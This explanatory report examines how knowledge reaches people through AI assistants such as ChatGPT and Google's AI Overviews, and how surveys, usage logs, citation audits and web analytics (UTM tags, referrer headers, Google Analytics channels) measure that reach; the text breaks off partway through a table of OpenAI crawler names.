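# How much public knowledge reaches people through AI assistants, and how it is measured

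## What does it mean for knowledge to reach someone through an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, that answers questions in prose. Before assistants, someone who wanted a fact from the web usually typed a few words into a search engine and opened one of the links. The website's visitor count therefore gave a rough idea of how many people the fact had reached. An assistant gives the answer directly to the reader, who can stop there, so the website may get no visit even if its page supplied all the substance of the answer.

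It is hard to tell how much public knowledge now reaches people through AI assistants, because the companies that run them hold the records of what people asked and what the assistants answered. Everyone else has to rely on indirect evidence: survey responses, the links included in answers, and the number of visitors who reach a website from an assistant. Each kind of evidence comes from a different stage between asking a question and visiting a website.

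### One question, step by step

Google's guide for website owners uses the example of how to fix a lawn full of weeds. Suppose someone types this question into ChatGPT.

The model behind ChatGPT was trained on a great deal of text about lawns and can answer from that alone, or it can search the web first. In *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, OpenAI says only that the assistant "may search the web automatically" when a question would benefit from current information. How often a search happens depends heavily on the model. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Such gaps come partly from the standing instructions each company gives its model. When the researchers gave another OpenAI model, o4-mini, the search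 instructions of GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's 140.

The same researchers collected logs that 613 people donated from their everyday use. ChatGPT searched the web in about 6% of its exchanges (42,273 of 690,754), and the share of exchanges with a search has been rising on all four platforms in the study. These exchanges cover everything people do with a chatbot, so the share for factual questions alone is probably higher.

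Training may well be enough for a chatbot to answer questions about weeds, but not about last week's news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on news from a two-week period after the models' training data ended. The chatbots answered 89–97% of the questions correctly with search and 51–61% without it.

If the model searches, it rarely submits the question as typed. Google's version, which the company calls "query fan-out", writes several related queries and runs them at once, such as "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn". ChatGPT also searches in rounds. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT first searches for a short string of keywords, then runs a narrower query once it has the first results. Fetching web pages to use in an answer is called retrieval.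 In the donated logs, ChatGPT ran about three queries and got back about 43 results for each prompt that led it to search.

Users see few of those results. A citation is a link or named source that the assistant shows with its answer, and ChatGPT's answers that used search had about four on average. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for software developers, makes the same distinction. Citations show only the most relevant references, while a separate field lists every page the model consulted and is often longer.

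An assistant's answer can also draw on pages it doesn't cite, so the person with the weedy lawn can take advice from a page whose name never appears on the screen. Amani and colleagues broke answers into single claims and used an AI judge to check each one against the pages the assistant had retrieved. Depending on the platform and setting, between 14% and 53% of claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by pages the assistant had retrieved but not cited. Upwards of 15–20% of claims had no support in any retrieved page and probably came from training. The figures don't establish where a claim came from, because a model may have learned a fact in training and then found it again in a search result.

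AI assistants sometimes answer without citing any source. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of the citations in AI answers to mental health questions, found no citations in 7.3% of answers from the consumer products and 19.8% of answers that the researchers obtained through the companies' APIs (the interfaces other software uses to call a model). One of the models, gpt-5.4-mini, searched in only about half of its requests. When it did not search, it cited nothing, but its answers could still look substantial, averaging more than 1,300 characters.

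The person then reads the answer and may click a citation. If they do, their browser opens the website, and the site's analytics software logs a visit. ChatGPT adds the label utm_source=chatgpt.com to the link's address, which helps the site identify where the visit came from, according to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* page. Some clicks from assistants arrive without a label.

### Three places to get an AI answer

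ChatGPT is a standalone assistant, which means people go to its app or website on purpose. OpenAI logs the conversation, and outsiders learn nothing about it unless the user donates the log, takes part in a study or clicks through to a website.

The same person might have typed the question into Google and seen an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows on some search results pages. Google's *AI features and your website* describes these summaries as a way to get the gist of a complicated question, meant for searches where they add something. The page still includes the usual links. Someone who reads an AI Overview may not have set out to use AI and may not remember doing so, which makes this use hard to measure by survey. But the results page is public, so a researcher can run the same search and check whether a summary appears.

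AI Mode is Google's conversational search, in which an AI answer replaces the usual results page. Google counts each follow-up question as a new query, according to its *What are impressions, position, and clicks?* Someone who asks about weeds and then asks four more questions about the same lawn therefore generates five queries.

Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode are becoming harder to tell apart. *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (Kerns, 2026) reported that some AI Overviews on desktop now open fully expanded, with an "Ask anything" box that leads into AI Mode. *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like* (Schwartz, 2026) described how, in November, Google turned the AI Mode button on its home page into a switch between the two interfaces. One search for lawn advice can now easily pass through both.

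Website owners have a source of data for both products that standalone assistants don't exactly match. Search Console is Google's dashboard showing owners how their pages do in Google Search. Its report on AI features at first gave only impressions, roughly the number of times Google showed a link to the site. Since December 1, 2026, it has also given clicks and the clickthrough rate (clicks divided by impressions), according to Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*. Owners see data only for their own site, and only from answers that linked to it.

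### Exposure, citation, click, visit

An exposure is one person seeing one answer, whether or not they click anything. Exposures are the right measure of how much knowledge reaches people through assistants, but they are also the hardest to count from outside the companies that run the assistants.

Citations are much easier to collect, since anyone can put questions to an assistant and save the links. But the number of citations is a poor measure of the number of answers. AI Overviews in *Sources of Truth* averaged about 10 citations each. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search products, ChatGPT averaged about 20 sources per answer on one topic and about 10 on another. At those rates, 100,000 citations could come from 5,000 answers or 10,000, and the count would leave out any answers without citations.

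Google counts an impression for a link inside an AI Overview only once the user has scrolled or expanded it into view, so someone can read the summary without a link further down earning an impression. Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)* also counts two links to the same site in one answer as a single impression in the site's total.

A click is the act of opening one of the links. Google's rules matter here too: if a user opens a page, comes back and opens it again from the same link, that is one click, and a click that stays inside Google is none. A search after which the user opens no outside website from the results page is a zero-click search. The term describes what someone did with a mouse or a thumb, and it covers the reader who got a full answer as well as the one who gave up. (How many clicks AI summaries take away from websites is a separate matter, and it takes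 a comparison with searches that had no summary.)

A referral is a visit to a website that began with a click on another site or app. The website's software records a visit as coming from an AI assistant only if the visit arrives with information that identifies its source. Otherwise the visit is untraced, and the software records it in another category.

Recorded visits are a biased sample of exposures, because people who click differ from people who don't, and some of them click because they doubt what they have just read. OpenAI tells users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer. If more users did this, visits from ChatGPT would rise while people relied less on unchecked answers.

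### From questions to recorded visits

The steps combine into a simple identity:

**recorded visits = questions × share of answers with citations × links per cited answer × chance of a click per link × share of clicks the site can identify**

"Questions" here means questions that got an AI answer, so a Google search without an AI Overview doesn't count. The later factors are cited answers per question, links per cited answer, clicks per link, and recorded visits per click. Each denominator cancels with the quantity before it, so the identity holds by definition as long as every factor describes the same questions over the same period.

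Here is an example with invented numbers. People ask an assistant 1,000,000 questions, and 30% of the answers carry citations, which makes 300,000 cited answers. At five links each, the assistant shows 1,500,000 links. Readers click one link in a hundred, or 15,000 in all. Websites can identify 60% of those clicks as coming from the assistant:

1,000,000 × 0.3 × 5 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 9,000 recorded visits

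The 9,000 visits compare with 300,000 answers that cited sources and 700,000 that cited nothing. The websites also received 6,000 untraced visits. If all the sites pooled their data, they would have one recorded visit for every 111 questions and no record of the 700,000 uncited answers.

A change in any factor changes the number of recorded visits. If questions fall by a fifth, to 800,000, while better labelling raises the identifiable share of clicks from 60% to 90%, recorded visits rise from 9,000 to 10,800. A publisher would see traffic from AI grow by 20% even though people asked the assistant 20% fewer questions. If questions instead double from the original one million and the chance of a click halves, recorded visits stay at 9,000.

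Companies change these factors for reasons unrelated to how much people rely on the product. In May 2026, Google changed how it shows links in AI Overviews and AI Mode (Budaraju, 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*). A redesign like this can change the number of links, the chance that a reader clicks each one, or both, since readers shown ten links instead of five are unlikely to click twice as often.

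No single instrument observes the whole chain.

| Quantity | Instruments that observe it |
|---|---|
| Questions | Surveys; companies' usage logs; logs donated by users |
| Share of answers with citations | Audits that put set questions to assistants; donated logs |
| Links per cited answer | Audits; donated logs |
| Chance of a click per link | Search Console, for one site's links in Google's AI features; panel data (browsing records from a sample of people); browsing experiments |
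| Share of clicks the site can identify | Test clicks from a known assistant, checked against the site's analytics |
| Recorded visits | Site analytics; referral tags; publisher traffic data |

The available measurements don't always exactly match the quantities in the identity. Search Console's clickthrough rate leaves out AI Overview links that the user never scrolled to. If half the links in the invented example had stayed out of view, Search Console would show the 1% chance of a click per link as a rate of about 2%. An audit's share of cited answers is specific to the questions the auditors chose, and the search rates above suggest that it can also change a great deal with the model.

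Errors of this kind multiply when an analyst uses the identity to estimate the number of questions from the number of visits. If the analyst starts from the same 9,000 recorded visits and knows each of the other four factors only to within a factor of two in either direction (with the identifiable share of clicks capped at 100%), the number of questions could be anything from 75,000 to 16 million.

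## How many people get information from AI assistants, and about what?

Surveys and usage logs give different figures because surveys count people and logs count messages. A survey gives equal weight to everyone who says they use a chatbot for some purpose, however often they use it, while in a log one heavy user can outweigh dozens of occasional ones. About four in ten American adults say they use chatbots to look up information. In ChatGPT's logs, between a fifth and a half of messages are requests for information, depending on how broadly the category is defined.

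### News

The polling firm YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the *Digital News Report 2026* by the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. Each week, 10% used an AI chatbot for news, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called AI their main source of news. Weekly use was 17% among people aged 18 to 24 and 5% in the oldest age group.

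The growth in the use of AI chatbots for news came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The UK and the US are not on that list, although chatbot use in the UK grew substantially before the survey. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, counted 1.8 billion UK visits to ChatGPT in the first eight months of 2025, up from 368 million in the same months of 2024, according to ICTbusiness' *UK Users Are Turning to AI Search*. Most of the additional visits were probably not about news.

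Far more people still get news from older sources than from chatbots. In the same survey, 54% got news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news websites and apps. Adding chatbots to social media and video raises the total only from 54% to 56%, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). So roughly four in five people who get news from chatbots also get it from social media or video.

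The Reuters Institute can't calculate a margin of error for the rise from 7% to 10%, because its samples come from online panels and aren't random. As a rule of thumb, the Institute's *Methodology* treats differences of two percentage points or less as not meaningful, so this three-point rise is only just above the threshold. In India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, the samples represent younger English speakers rather than the whole country. These people are likely early adopters, so the survey probably overstates chatbot use there.

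Respondents also have to decide for themselves what counts as "news". Someone who asks ChatGPT why petrol has become expensive may get an answer based on this week's reporting, but still say no when a pollster asks whether they use AI for news. Among people who said yes, the most common use was asking a follow-up question (42%), ahead of getting the latest news (35%). For a separate project, the Institute has interviewed 40 people in four countries about what they consider news.

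### Health, study and everyday facts

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 US adults by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. About half of adults used chatbots, and about a quarter used them every day. About 40% used them to search for information, but only 13% used them to get news.

Pew's figure for overall chatbot use rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026 and 51% in June, but the question changed between 2024 and 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). In 2024, Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, which covers anyone who had tried one once. In 2026, it asked "Do you ever use" one, which sounds more like a habit. The new wording should, if anything, have lowered the figure, so the rise is probably real.

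UK surveys find similar levels of use. Ofcom found that 54% of adults use AI tools, according to IBC. The *Public Engagement Survey* by the government's technology department (DSIT) found that 59% had used generative AI in the last three months. The benefit people named most often was easier access to information or advice, at 47%.

Health is the subject with the most detailed survey data. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found in June that 34% of US adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and a fifth to understand lab results. Since 51% of adults used chatbots at all, about two in three chatbot users had used them for health.

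In other surveys, the share of Americans who get health information from chatbots ranges from 7% to about 40%, depending on the question. Gallup found that one in four US adults used AI for health information in late 2025, according to HealthDay (2026). EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* cites an October 2025 Pew survey in which 7% did so often or extremely often and 59% never did. The other 40% or so did so at least occasionally, which is more than Pew found eight months later with its list of eight reasons, even though chatbot use rose in the meantime. A question about frequency probably picks up people who did something once or twice and wouldn't otherwise think to mention it.

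### What people ask ChatGPT

Usage logs don't depend on anyone's memory. The best-known log study is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI staff and the Harvard economist David Deming. It covers a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 through June 2025. An OpenAI model, GPT-5, put each sampled message into one of 24 topics, and no human read the users' messages. The researchers then combined the topics into a few broad groups.

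Deming explained on his blog, forklightning, why he and his coauthors classified single messages but gave the model the ten previous messages as context. Some people keep one long conversation that jumps between topics, so a label for the whole conversation would mean little, but a message such as "and the other one?" is hard to interpret on its own. A second classifier sorted messages by intent: asking (seeking information or advice), doing (having ChatGPT produce something) or expressing (neither).

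The table compares the three largest topic groups with those in a later study of logs that users donated, described below.

| Topic group | What it includes | Chatterji and colleagues | Donated logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | Tutoring, how-to advice, health and fitness, creative ideas | 28.3% | 28.8% |
| Writing | Editing, drafting, translation | 28.1% | 21.5% |
| Seeking information | Facts about people, places and things; products; recipes | 21.3% | 22.0% |

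"Seeking information" is the closest of these categories to ordinary web search, and it grew from 14% to 24% of use in a year, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. But it is too narrow to measure how much knowledge reaches people, because it leaves out tutoring, which makes up 10.2% of all messages. A student's request for an explanation of photosynthesis, for example, is counted under practical guidance. "Asking" is a better measure in some ways, and it covered 49% of messages, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the company's summary of the study.

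Combining the two classifiers gives a figure in between. Deming reports that about 90% of information-seeking messages and 70% of guidance messages were asking messages. Together, these asking messages made up about 39% of all messages (0.9 × 21.3% + 0.7 × 28.3%).

These shares are not precise enough to justify decimal places. *How People Use ChatGPT*, Thoughtful Technologist's critique of the study, pointed out that the researchers checked their classifiers against human judgement on only 149 public conversations, and that the human labellers often disagreed with each other.

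OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data release called Signals, and by October its *Signals individual data* (2026) ran through September 2026. Practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and asking was still the largest category outside work. Making and analysing images and other media grew fastest, reaching 7.8% of messages.

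Signals covers only accounts that individuals manage for themselves, and it excludes users who have declared an age under 18 or opted out of having their data used for training, according to OpenAI (2026). It also excludes the education version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the data therefore understate educational use. Because schoolchildren are missing too, the true share of study questions could be much higher than the share in the logs.

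OpenAI publishes only totals, so outsiders can't re-analyse its data. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, instead paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their entire ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. They used a smaller OpenAI model to apply OpenAI's 24 topics, which produced the shares in the table's last column. The match is somewhat reassuring, but any bias that the two OpenAI models share would show up in both columns. Another limitation is that the donors were people who do paid tasks online; two thirds were men, and many were students.

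The study's more useful analysis used software to group similar conversations instead of using OpenAI's categories. Health and wellness was the largest group in India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%). Current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria (7.0%), and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan. Coursework made up about a fifth of conversations across the four countries.

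Surveys and logs can give very different figures for health and both be right. Two in three American chatbot users ask about health, but all the health-related groups together make up only about 10% of conversations in the Indian logs and 17% in the Brazilian ones. The countries differ, but the larger reason for the gap is that most people ask about health only now and then. Heavy users widen the gap further. The typical donor had 60 conversations and the average was 162, so a minority of donors supplied most of the data.

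### How many answers a day?

Logs can give a rough count of the informational answers people see, at least for ChatGPT. In July 2025, its roughly 700 million weekly users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, or between three and four each on average. If each message gets one answer, and 24% to 49% of messages seek information, people saw between 600 million and 1.2 billion informational answers a day.

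ChatGPT has since grown to more than 1 billion users, according to OpenAI. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* (2026) reports this as the company's weekly figure. If the average user still sends as many messages as before, the range becomes roughly 860 million to 1.75 billion answers a day. That average may have risen or fallen. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, but a fast-growing service also has many newcomers who are still trying it out.

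ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbot websites fell from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026, while Gemini's rose from under 9% to more than a quarter, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). Similarweb, which estimates website and app traffic, puts the total for all AI chatbot websites at 9.5 billion visits a month from 655 million unique visitors. It also found that AI Overviews kept spreading on Google's search pages, while use of Google's AI Mode grew fast at first, then levelled off and began to dip.

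Most AI use happens in apps, which counts of web visits miss. Search Engine Land's *AI assistants now equal 56% of global search engine volume* reported that Ethan Smith of the marketing firm Graphite combined Similarweb's estimates of app and web use and got 45 billion AI sessions a month. By his count, AI use equaled 56% of search engine volume worldwide and 34% in the US. Apps accounted for 83% of the sessions, according to Smith's study, *AI Is Much Bigger*. Without them, AI use would equal only about a tenth of search volume.

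The 56% counts every AI session, including those spent drafting emails or making pictures. If about half of sessions were for asking, as in OpenAI's log study, the comparable figure would be about 29%. If only the narrower information-seeking category counted, it would be about 13%. Not every AI session replaces a search, either. Smith found that combined use of search engines and AI assistants had grown 26% since 2023.

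### People who don't know they used AI

Survey respondents can report only what they noticed, and an AI Overview is easier to overlook than a chatbot. When Pew asked directly about AI summaries in search results, 60% of US adults said they read them, 30% said they didn't and 10% weren't sure.

More Americans therefore read AI search summaries than use chatbots. The true share who read them is probably above 60%, since some of the 10% who were unsure must have read one. Some of the 30% who said they hadn't very likely have too, since Similarweb finds AI Overviews on more than 43% of US searches.

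The Digital News Report's 10% also leaves out AI search summaries, because the question was about standalone chatbots. The Reuters Institute notes that Google switches AI Overviews off for some searches about breaking news but shows them for background questions about the same events. Someone who searches for the history behind a war and reads the AI summary has got news from AI, but that use doesn't count towards the 10%.

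Even among people who know what they used, few can say how many questions they asked a chatbot last week, let alone how many were about health. Researchers could test people's recall by asking those who donated their logs the usual survey questions and comparing the answers with what they had typed.

### How often does the assistant search the web?

Even a perfect count of questions wouldn't show how many answers drew on web pages. According to Search Engine Land, ChatGPT searches the web when a user asks about recent events or requests sources, or when the model's confidence is low.

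Published estimates of how often AI assistants search the web vary widely. The marketing-data company Semrush studied the browsing records of a large US panel from October 2024 to February 2026. According to MediaPost's *Search Fills Gaps For AI Chat Queries*, web search was enabled on 34.5% of ChatGPT queries at the end of that period, down from 46% at the start. The share of sessions with search enabled fluctuated between 15% and 66.3%. The many models OpenAI released over the period are a likelier cause than changes in people's curiosity, since models differ so much in how often they search.

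By contrast, ChatGPT searched in only about 6% of exchanges in the logs that Amani and colleagues collected. Part of the gap could come from counting sessions rather than exchanges, since one search is enough to make a whole session count. But Semrush found an average of 1.75 queries per session in February 2026, so a 6% rate per query would produce searches in at most about 10.5% of sessions. "Search-enabled" may therefore include sessions in which search was available but the model didn't use it. The two groups of users may also have asked different things.

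Similarweb's data support the lower figure. The company found that 6.8% of US ChatGPT prompts got a citation in May 2026, up from 1.6% in June 2025. Citations jumped in October and then fell back for about four months, which fits Semrush's finding that searches declined every month from November to February. Rates also varied widely by subject, with about 23% of travel prompts getting a citation, compared with fewer than 4% of those about professional services.

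A study that counts citations misses the answers without them. Many of the prompts that got no citations were requests to write or edit something, where nobody would expect a source. But even if every citation in Similarweb's data was in an answer to an information-seeking message, and such messages were still 24% of the total, as in mid-2025, about 72% of information-seeking messages would have got an answer with no source.

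## Can a website tell that a visitor came from an AI assistant?

An answer without links sends nobody to a website. When someone clicks a link in an answer, the website can identify where they came from by the referrer header, which the browser sends, or the UTM tag, which is part of the link's address. Both are easily lost. In October 2026, a bug caused many of ChatGPT's links to lose both. Recorded visits from ChatGPT to one group of websites fell by more than half in a week, although most of the visitors were probably still arriving.

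### From click to channel

Suppose the person with the weedy lawn clicks a citation in ChatGPT that links to a gardening website. Their browser's request for the page may include a referrer header, a line that identifies the page the visitor came from. According to Ahrefs' *AI Assistants Are Breaking Web Analytics and Hurting Their Future*, ChatGPT uses a common privacy setting that makes browsers send only the domain, so the gardening site receives chatgpt.com but not the conversation.

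The link may also have a UTM tag, the label that OpenAI adds to ChatGPT's links, so the address looks something like this:

`gardening.example/lawn-weeds?utm_source=chatgpt.com`

The text after the question mark is there for analytics software, and the page loads the same way without it. A full tag usually gives a source and a medium, but ChatGPT's gives only a source. Google's *About traffic-source dimensions* defines the source as the particular site or app that sent the visitor, such as facebook.com, and the medium as the type of traffic, such as email or paid search.

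Google Analytics, Google's software for measuring website traffic, works out a source and a medium for each visit. It then uses a list of rules to put the visit in a channel, such as Direct or Organic Search. Google (2026) added a channel for AI assistants on May 13, but a visit from the sample address doesn't qualify for it under the rules in Google's *Default channel group*:

1. The tag sets the source to chatgpt.com. It has no medium, so the medium becomes "(not set)".
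2. The Direct channel requires the source "(direct)", so the visit isn't Direct.
3. Organic Search requires a source on Google's list of search sites or the medium "organic". The visit has neither.
4. AI Assistant requires the medium "ai-assistant", which Google Analytics assigns when the referrer header matches a list of assistants. A visit with only a tag has no header to match.
5. Referral requires the medium "referral", "app" or "link".
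6. No rule fits, so Google Analytics files the visit under Unassigned.

Google's documents don't settle how a visit from a tagged link is classified when the browser also sends a referrer header. *Default channel group* mentions no exception for tagged links, which suggests that the visit would go in the AI Assistant channel. But according to *Campaigns and traffic sources*, the referrer may set the traffic-source fields when nothing else has, and here the tag has already set the source. On that reading, the visit stays in Unassigned.

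In Search Engine Journal's *GA4's AI Assistant Channel Undercounts Your AI Traffic*, the marketer Itamar Blauer describes finding visits from chatgpt.com split across three channels (AI Assistant, Referral and Unassigned). He thinks the visits with no medium come mostly from ChatGPT's app, whose built-in browser tends to drop the referrer. That would fit visits that have a tag but no referrer header, since a visit with neither would have no source.

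ChatGPT visits with both signals have become rare. Clickport's *Why ChatGPT Traffic Shows as Direct in GA4 (2026)* (2026) analysed visits to websites that use Clickport, a competitor to Google Analytics. From October 16 to 21, 95% of the ChatGPT visits it could identify had the tag but no referrer header. Google Analytics would leave all of these out of its AI Assistant channel on either reading of the rules, so a site owner who looks only at that channel could be missing nearly all of their identifiable ChatGPT visits. However, the sample is small and most of it comes from one website.

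Google Analytics puts these visits in the wrong category but still records their source, so site owners can group them with a custom rule that ignores the medium. The rule also applies to past data.

### Which assistants count

Google hasn't published the full list of assistants that the channel recognises. It named ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in its May announcement, but by June its documentation listed ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Copilot and Grok. Google introduces the names with "like", so they may only be examples, though Blauer concluded that Google had quietly dropped Claude. Neither list included Perplexity, an AI search engine, and Blauer reported that visits from it were still going to Referral. In June, Google also introduced a separate field called Source Group, which has built-in grouping for Perplexity.

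The new channel also makes it harder to compare traffic before and after May. The search-marketing company seoClarity found that referrals from AI assistants rose 110% in a month, around the time the channel appeared, and that nearly all of the increase came from ChatGPT. It reasoned that a new channel would have affected other assistants too, so it attributed the increase to clickable brand links that ChatGPT had added to its answers. This check is sensible, but it can't rule out a change in ChatGPT's tags, which would also affect only ChatGPT.

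Clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode are still counted as Organic Search. They come from Google's own search pages and have the same google.com referrer as clicks on ordinary results, according to SearchPilot's *AI Platform Click Referrer Reference* (2026). A website therefore can't separate them from other search visits using the referrer header, and has to rely on Google's Search Console instead.

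When Google released AI Mode in the US in May 2025, clicks from it lacked even that referrer because its links made browsers withhold the header. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Tracking Referrer Issue A Bug* (2025) reported that John Mueller of Google had confirmed this was a bug. Until Google fixed it on May 28, the clicks looked like Direct visits.

The table shows where Google Analytics puts each kind of visit.

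| What the visit arrives with | Source / medium | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's referrer header only | chatgpt.com / ai-assistant | AI Assistant |
| ChatGPT's tag only | chatgpt.com / (not set) | Unassigned |
| ChatGPT's header and tag | Unclear from Google's documents | AI Assistant or Unassigned |
| Perplexity's referrer header | perplexity.ai / referral | Referral |
| A referrer header from AI Overviews or AI Mode | google / organic | Organic Search |
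| Neither a header nor a tag | (direct) / (none) | Direct |

### Recorded traffic can change when behaviour doesn't

Until June 2025, ChatGPT tagged its citations but not the links in the "More" section of its source list. When OpenAI extended the tag to those links, the search consultant Glenn Gabe told site owners to expect a jump in recorded ChatGPT traffic, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Updates To Improve Tracking In Analytics With More UTM Parameters* (2025). The change would have let sites trace visitors who clicked those links without sending a referrer header, even if the visitors' behavior stayed the same.

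The October 2026 bug had the opposite effect. From about October 8 or 9, links in the text of ChatGPT's answers had no tag and were set to withhold the referrer. In *OpenAI Removes UTM Parameters From ChatGPT Results*, Schwartz (2026) linked the change to the release of GPT-6 the week before but wasn't sure whether it was intentional. The next day, Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Traffic Drop Appears To Be A Tracking Problem* that analysts blamed the missing tags for sharp falls in ChatGPT traffic in several datasets. By then OpenAI had confirmed the bug to Cedric Huesler, an analyst at Adobe, and it began rolling out a fix on October 15, according to Clickport.

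To test whether visitors from ChatGPT were still coming, Huesler looked at about 500 pages that had been getting at least 5% of their visits from ChatGPT, and compared October 9–13 with the week before. Recorded ChatGPT visits fell by 31,000 a day, while Direct visits to the same pages rose by 26,000 a day, equal to about 84% of the loss. A general rise in traffic didn't cause the increase in Direct visits, because Search visits to those pages fell by 7%, in line with other pages.

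Visitors in the Direct channel also became more like ChatGPT's visitors. On mobile, 44% of them saw the consent banner shown to people new to a site, up from 36% the week before. Among ChatGPT visitors, the figure was 55%.

On Clickport's websites, identifiable ChatGPT visits fell by 57% during the bug and rose to 24% above their earlier level after the fix. Recorded visits of all kinds fell by 17% during the bug week, so part of the 57% drop may have been an ordinary dip in traffic. The fix restored the tag but not most of the referrer headers. The share of identified ChatGPT visits with a header fell from 33.1% before the bug to 4.8% afterwards.

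Website owners now rely almost entirely on the tag to recognise visits from ChatGPT, and OpenAI can change or remove it at any time. Smarty complains in *How to (& Why) Track Organic Traffic from ChatGPT in GA4* (2026) that ChatGPT loses tags with each update.

### How visits become untraced

Mobile and desktop apps are a common cause, because they often pass a link to the device's browser, which then has no previous page to name in a referrer header. SearchPilot estimates that nearly all visits from ChatGPT's phone app end up in Direct. This is probably too high for tagged links, because the tag is part of the address and should still be there when the browser opens the link. When Clickport tested a link that hid the referrer, the tag still arrived. SearchPilot's estimate is more plausible for Claude's apps, whose links have no tag. SearchPilot puts the share of visits counted as Direct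 at about 91% for the Gemini app and 30% for Perplexity's.

Even browsers omit the header for some links. Ahrefs found this with links in the "Researching websites" section of Gemini's Deep Research mode. Under ChatGPT's privacy setting, browsers also omit the header when a link leads to a site that uses unencrypted HTTP.

People also copy addresses from an answer and paste them into a browser, which then sends no referrer header. If the address has no tag either, the website can't tell that the visit came from an assistant. Copying can also make a website overcount visits from assistants. If someone opens a tagged link from ChatGPT and emails the full address to ten friends, the website may record ten more visits from ChatGPT, even if none of the friends has ever used it.

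Better tagging wouldn't identify people who read an assistant's answer and later search for a name in it. If ChatGPT recommends a brand of weedkiller and the reader looks it up on Google that evening, the manufacturer's site correctly records a visit from Google. Clickport suggests comparing three trends: identified AI visits, Direct's share of traffic and how often the brand name comes up in Google searches. If all three rise together, assistants are probably part of the reason, but Clickport calls this "a hint, not a measurement". It also suggests asking new customers how they found the site.

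### How large is the untraced share?

Loamly, a vendor that studies AI traffic, reported that 14,413 of 20,428 AI visits (70.6%) arrived without a referrer header, according to Clickport. SearchPilot cites the same percentage as the share of AI traffic that Google Analytics puts in Direct. The two measures differ, because a visit without a header can still have a tag that identifies its source. In Clickport's data from September 22 to October 22, 49.7% of the AI visits it identified had no header, and it could identify those visits only by their tags.

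A vendor can count AI visits that arrive without a referrer header only if it can recognise them some other way. If it uses a tag in the link, the visits are still traceable. If it infers the source from a visitor's behaviour, such as arriving directly on an obscure page, the estimate depends on the accuracy of that inference, which is hard to check because there is rarely a list of true AI visits outside controlled tests.

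Loamly attributed about 4.6% of the 446,000 visits in its dataset to AI, whereas Clickport attributed less than 1% of visits to AI. The gap could be due to differences between the websites or to a looser method of detection. Seer Interactive's *Your AI Traffic Is Hiding* suggests that visits from AI may be easier to trace than other kinds of hidden traffic, because ChatGPT and Perplexity pass referrer information by default. That argument has been weaker since October, when ChatGPT's referrers became scarce.

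With test clicks, a researcher doesn't have to infer where a visit came from. The researcher could click 100 links in each assistant, on each kind of device, and count how many visits arrive with a header or tag that identifies the assistant. This would give a loss rate for each combination of assistant and device. Combining those rates into one figure would require knowing how many real clicks come from each combination, and only the companies that run the assistants know that.

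If the untraced share were known, the correction would be simple:

**actual visits = recorded visits ÷ (1 − untraced share)**

If a website records 1,000 visits from assistants and 30% of all such visits are untraced, the actual number is 1,000 ÷ 0.7, or about 1,400. If 70% are untraced, it is 1,000 ÷ 0.3, or about 3,300. The total becomes more sensitive to the untraced share as that share rises, and an increase from 70% to 80% would raise it from about 3,300 to 5,000 visits.

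The untraced share has to be a share of all visits from assistants, including those the website can't identify. Putting Clickport's 49.7% into the formula, for example, would be a mistake, because it would roughly double the total to account for visits already among the 1,000.

Even the larger correction wouldn't make assistants a major source of traffic for most publishers. Chatbots accounted for less than 1% of publishers' page views in data from the analytics company Chartbeat, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). If 70% of chatbot traffic were untraced, the true share would be below about 3.3%.

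### What server logs add

Analytics software usually relies on a script that runs in the visitor's browser, so it misses most bots. A server log records every request, along with the name that the requesting software gives for itself. OpenAI uses different names for different jobs:

| Name in the log | What it does | What a request shows |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Collects pages that OpenAI may use for training | The page may become part of a future model's training data |
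| OAI-SearchBot | Finds pages for ChatGPT's search results | The page may appear in later answers |
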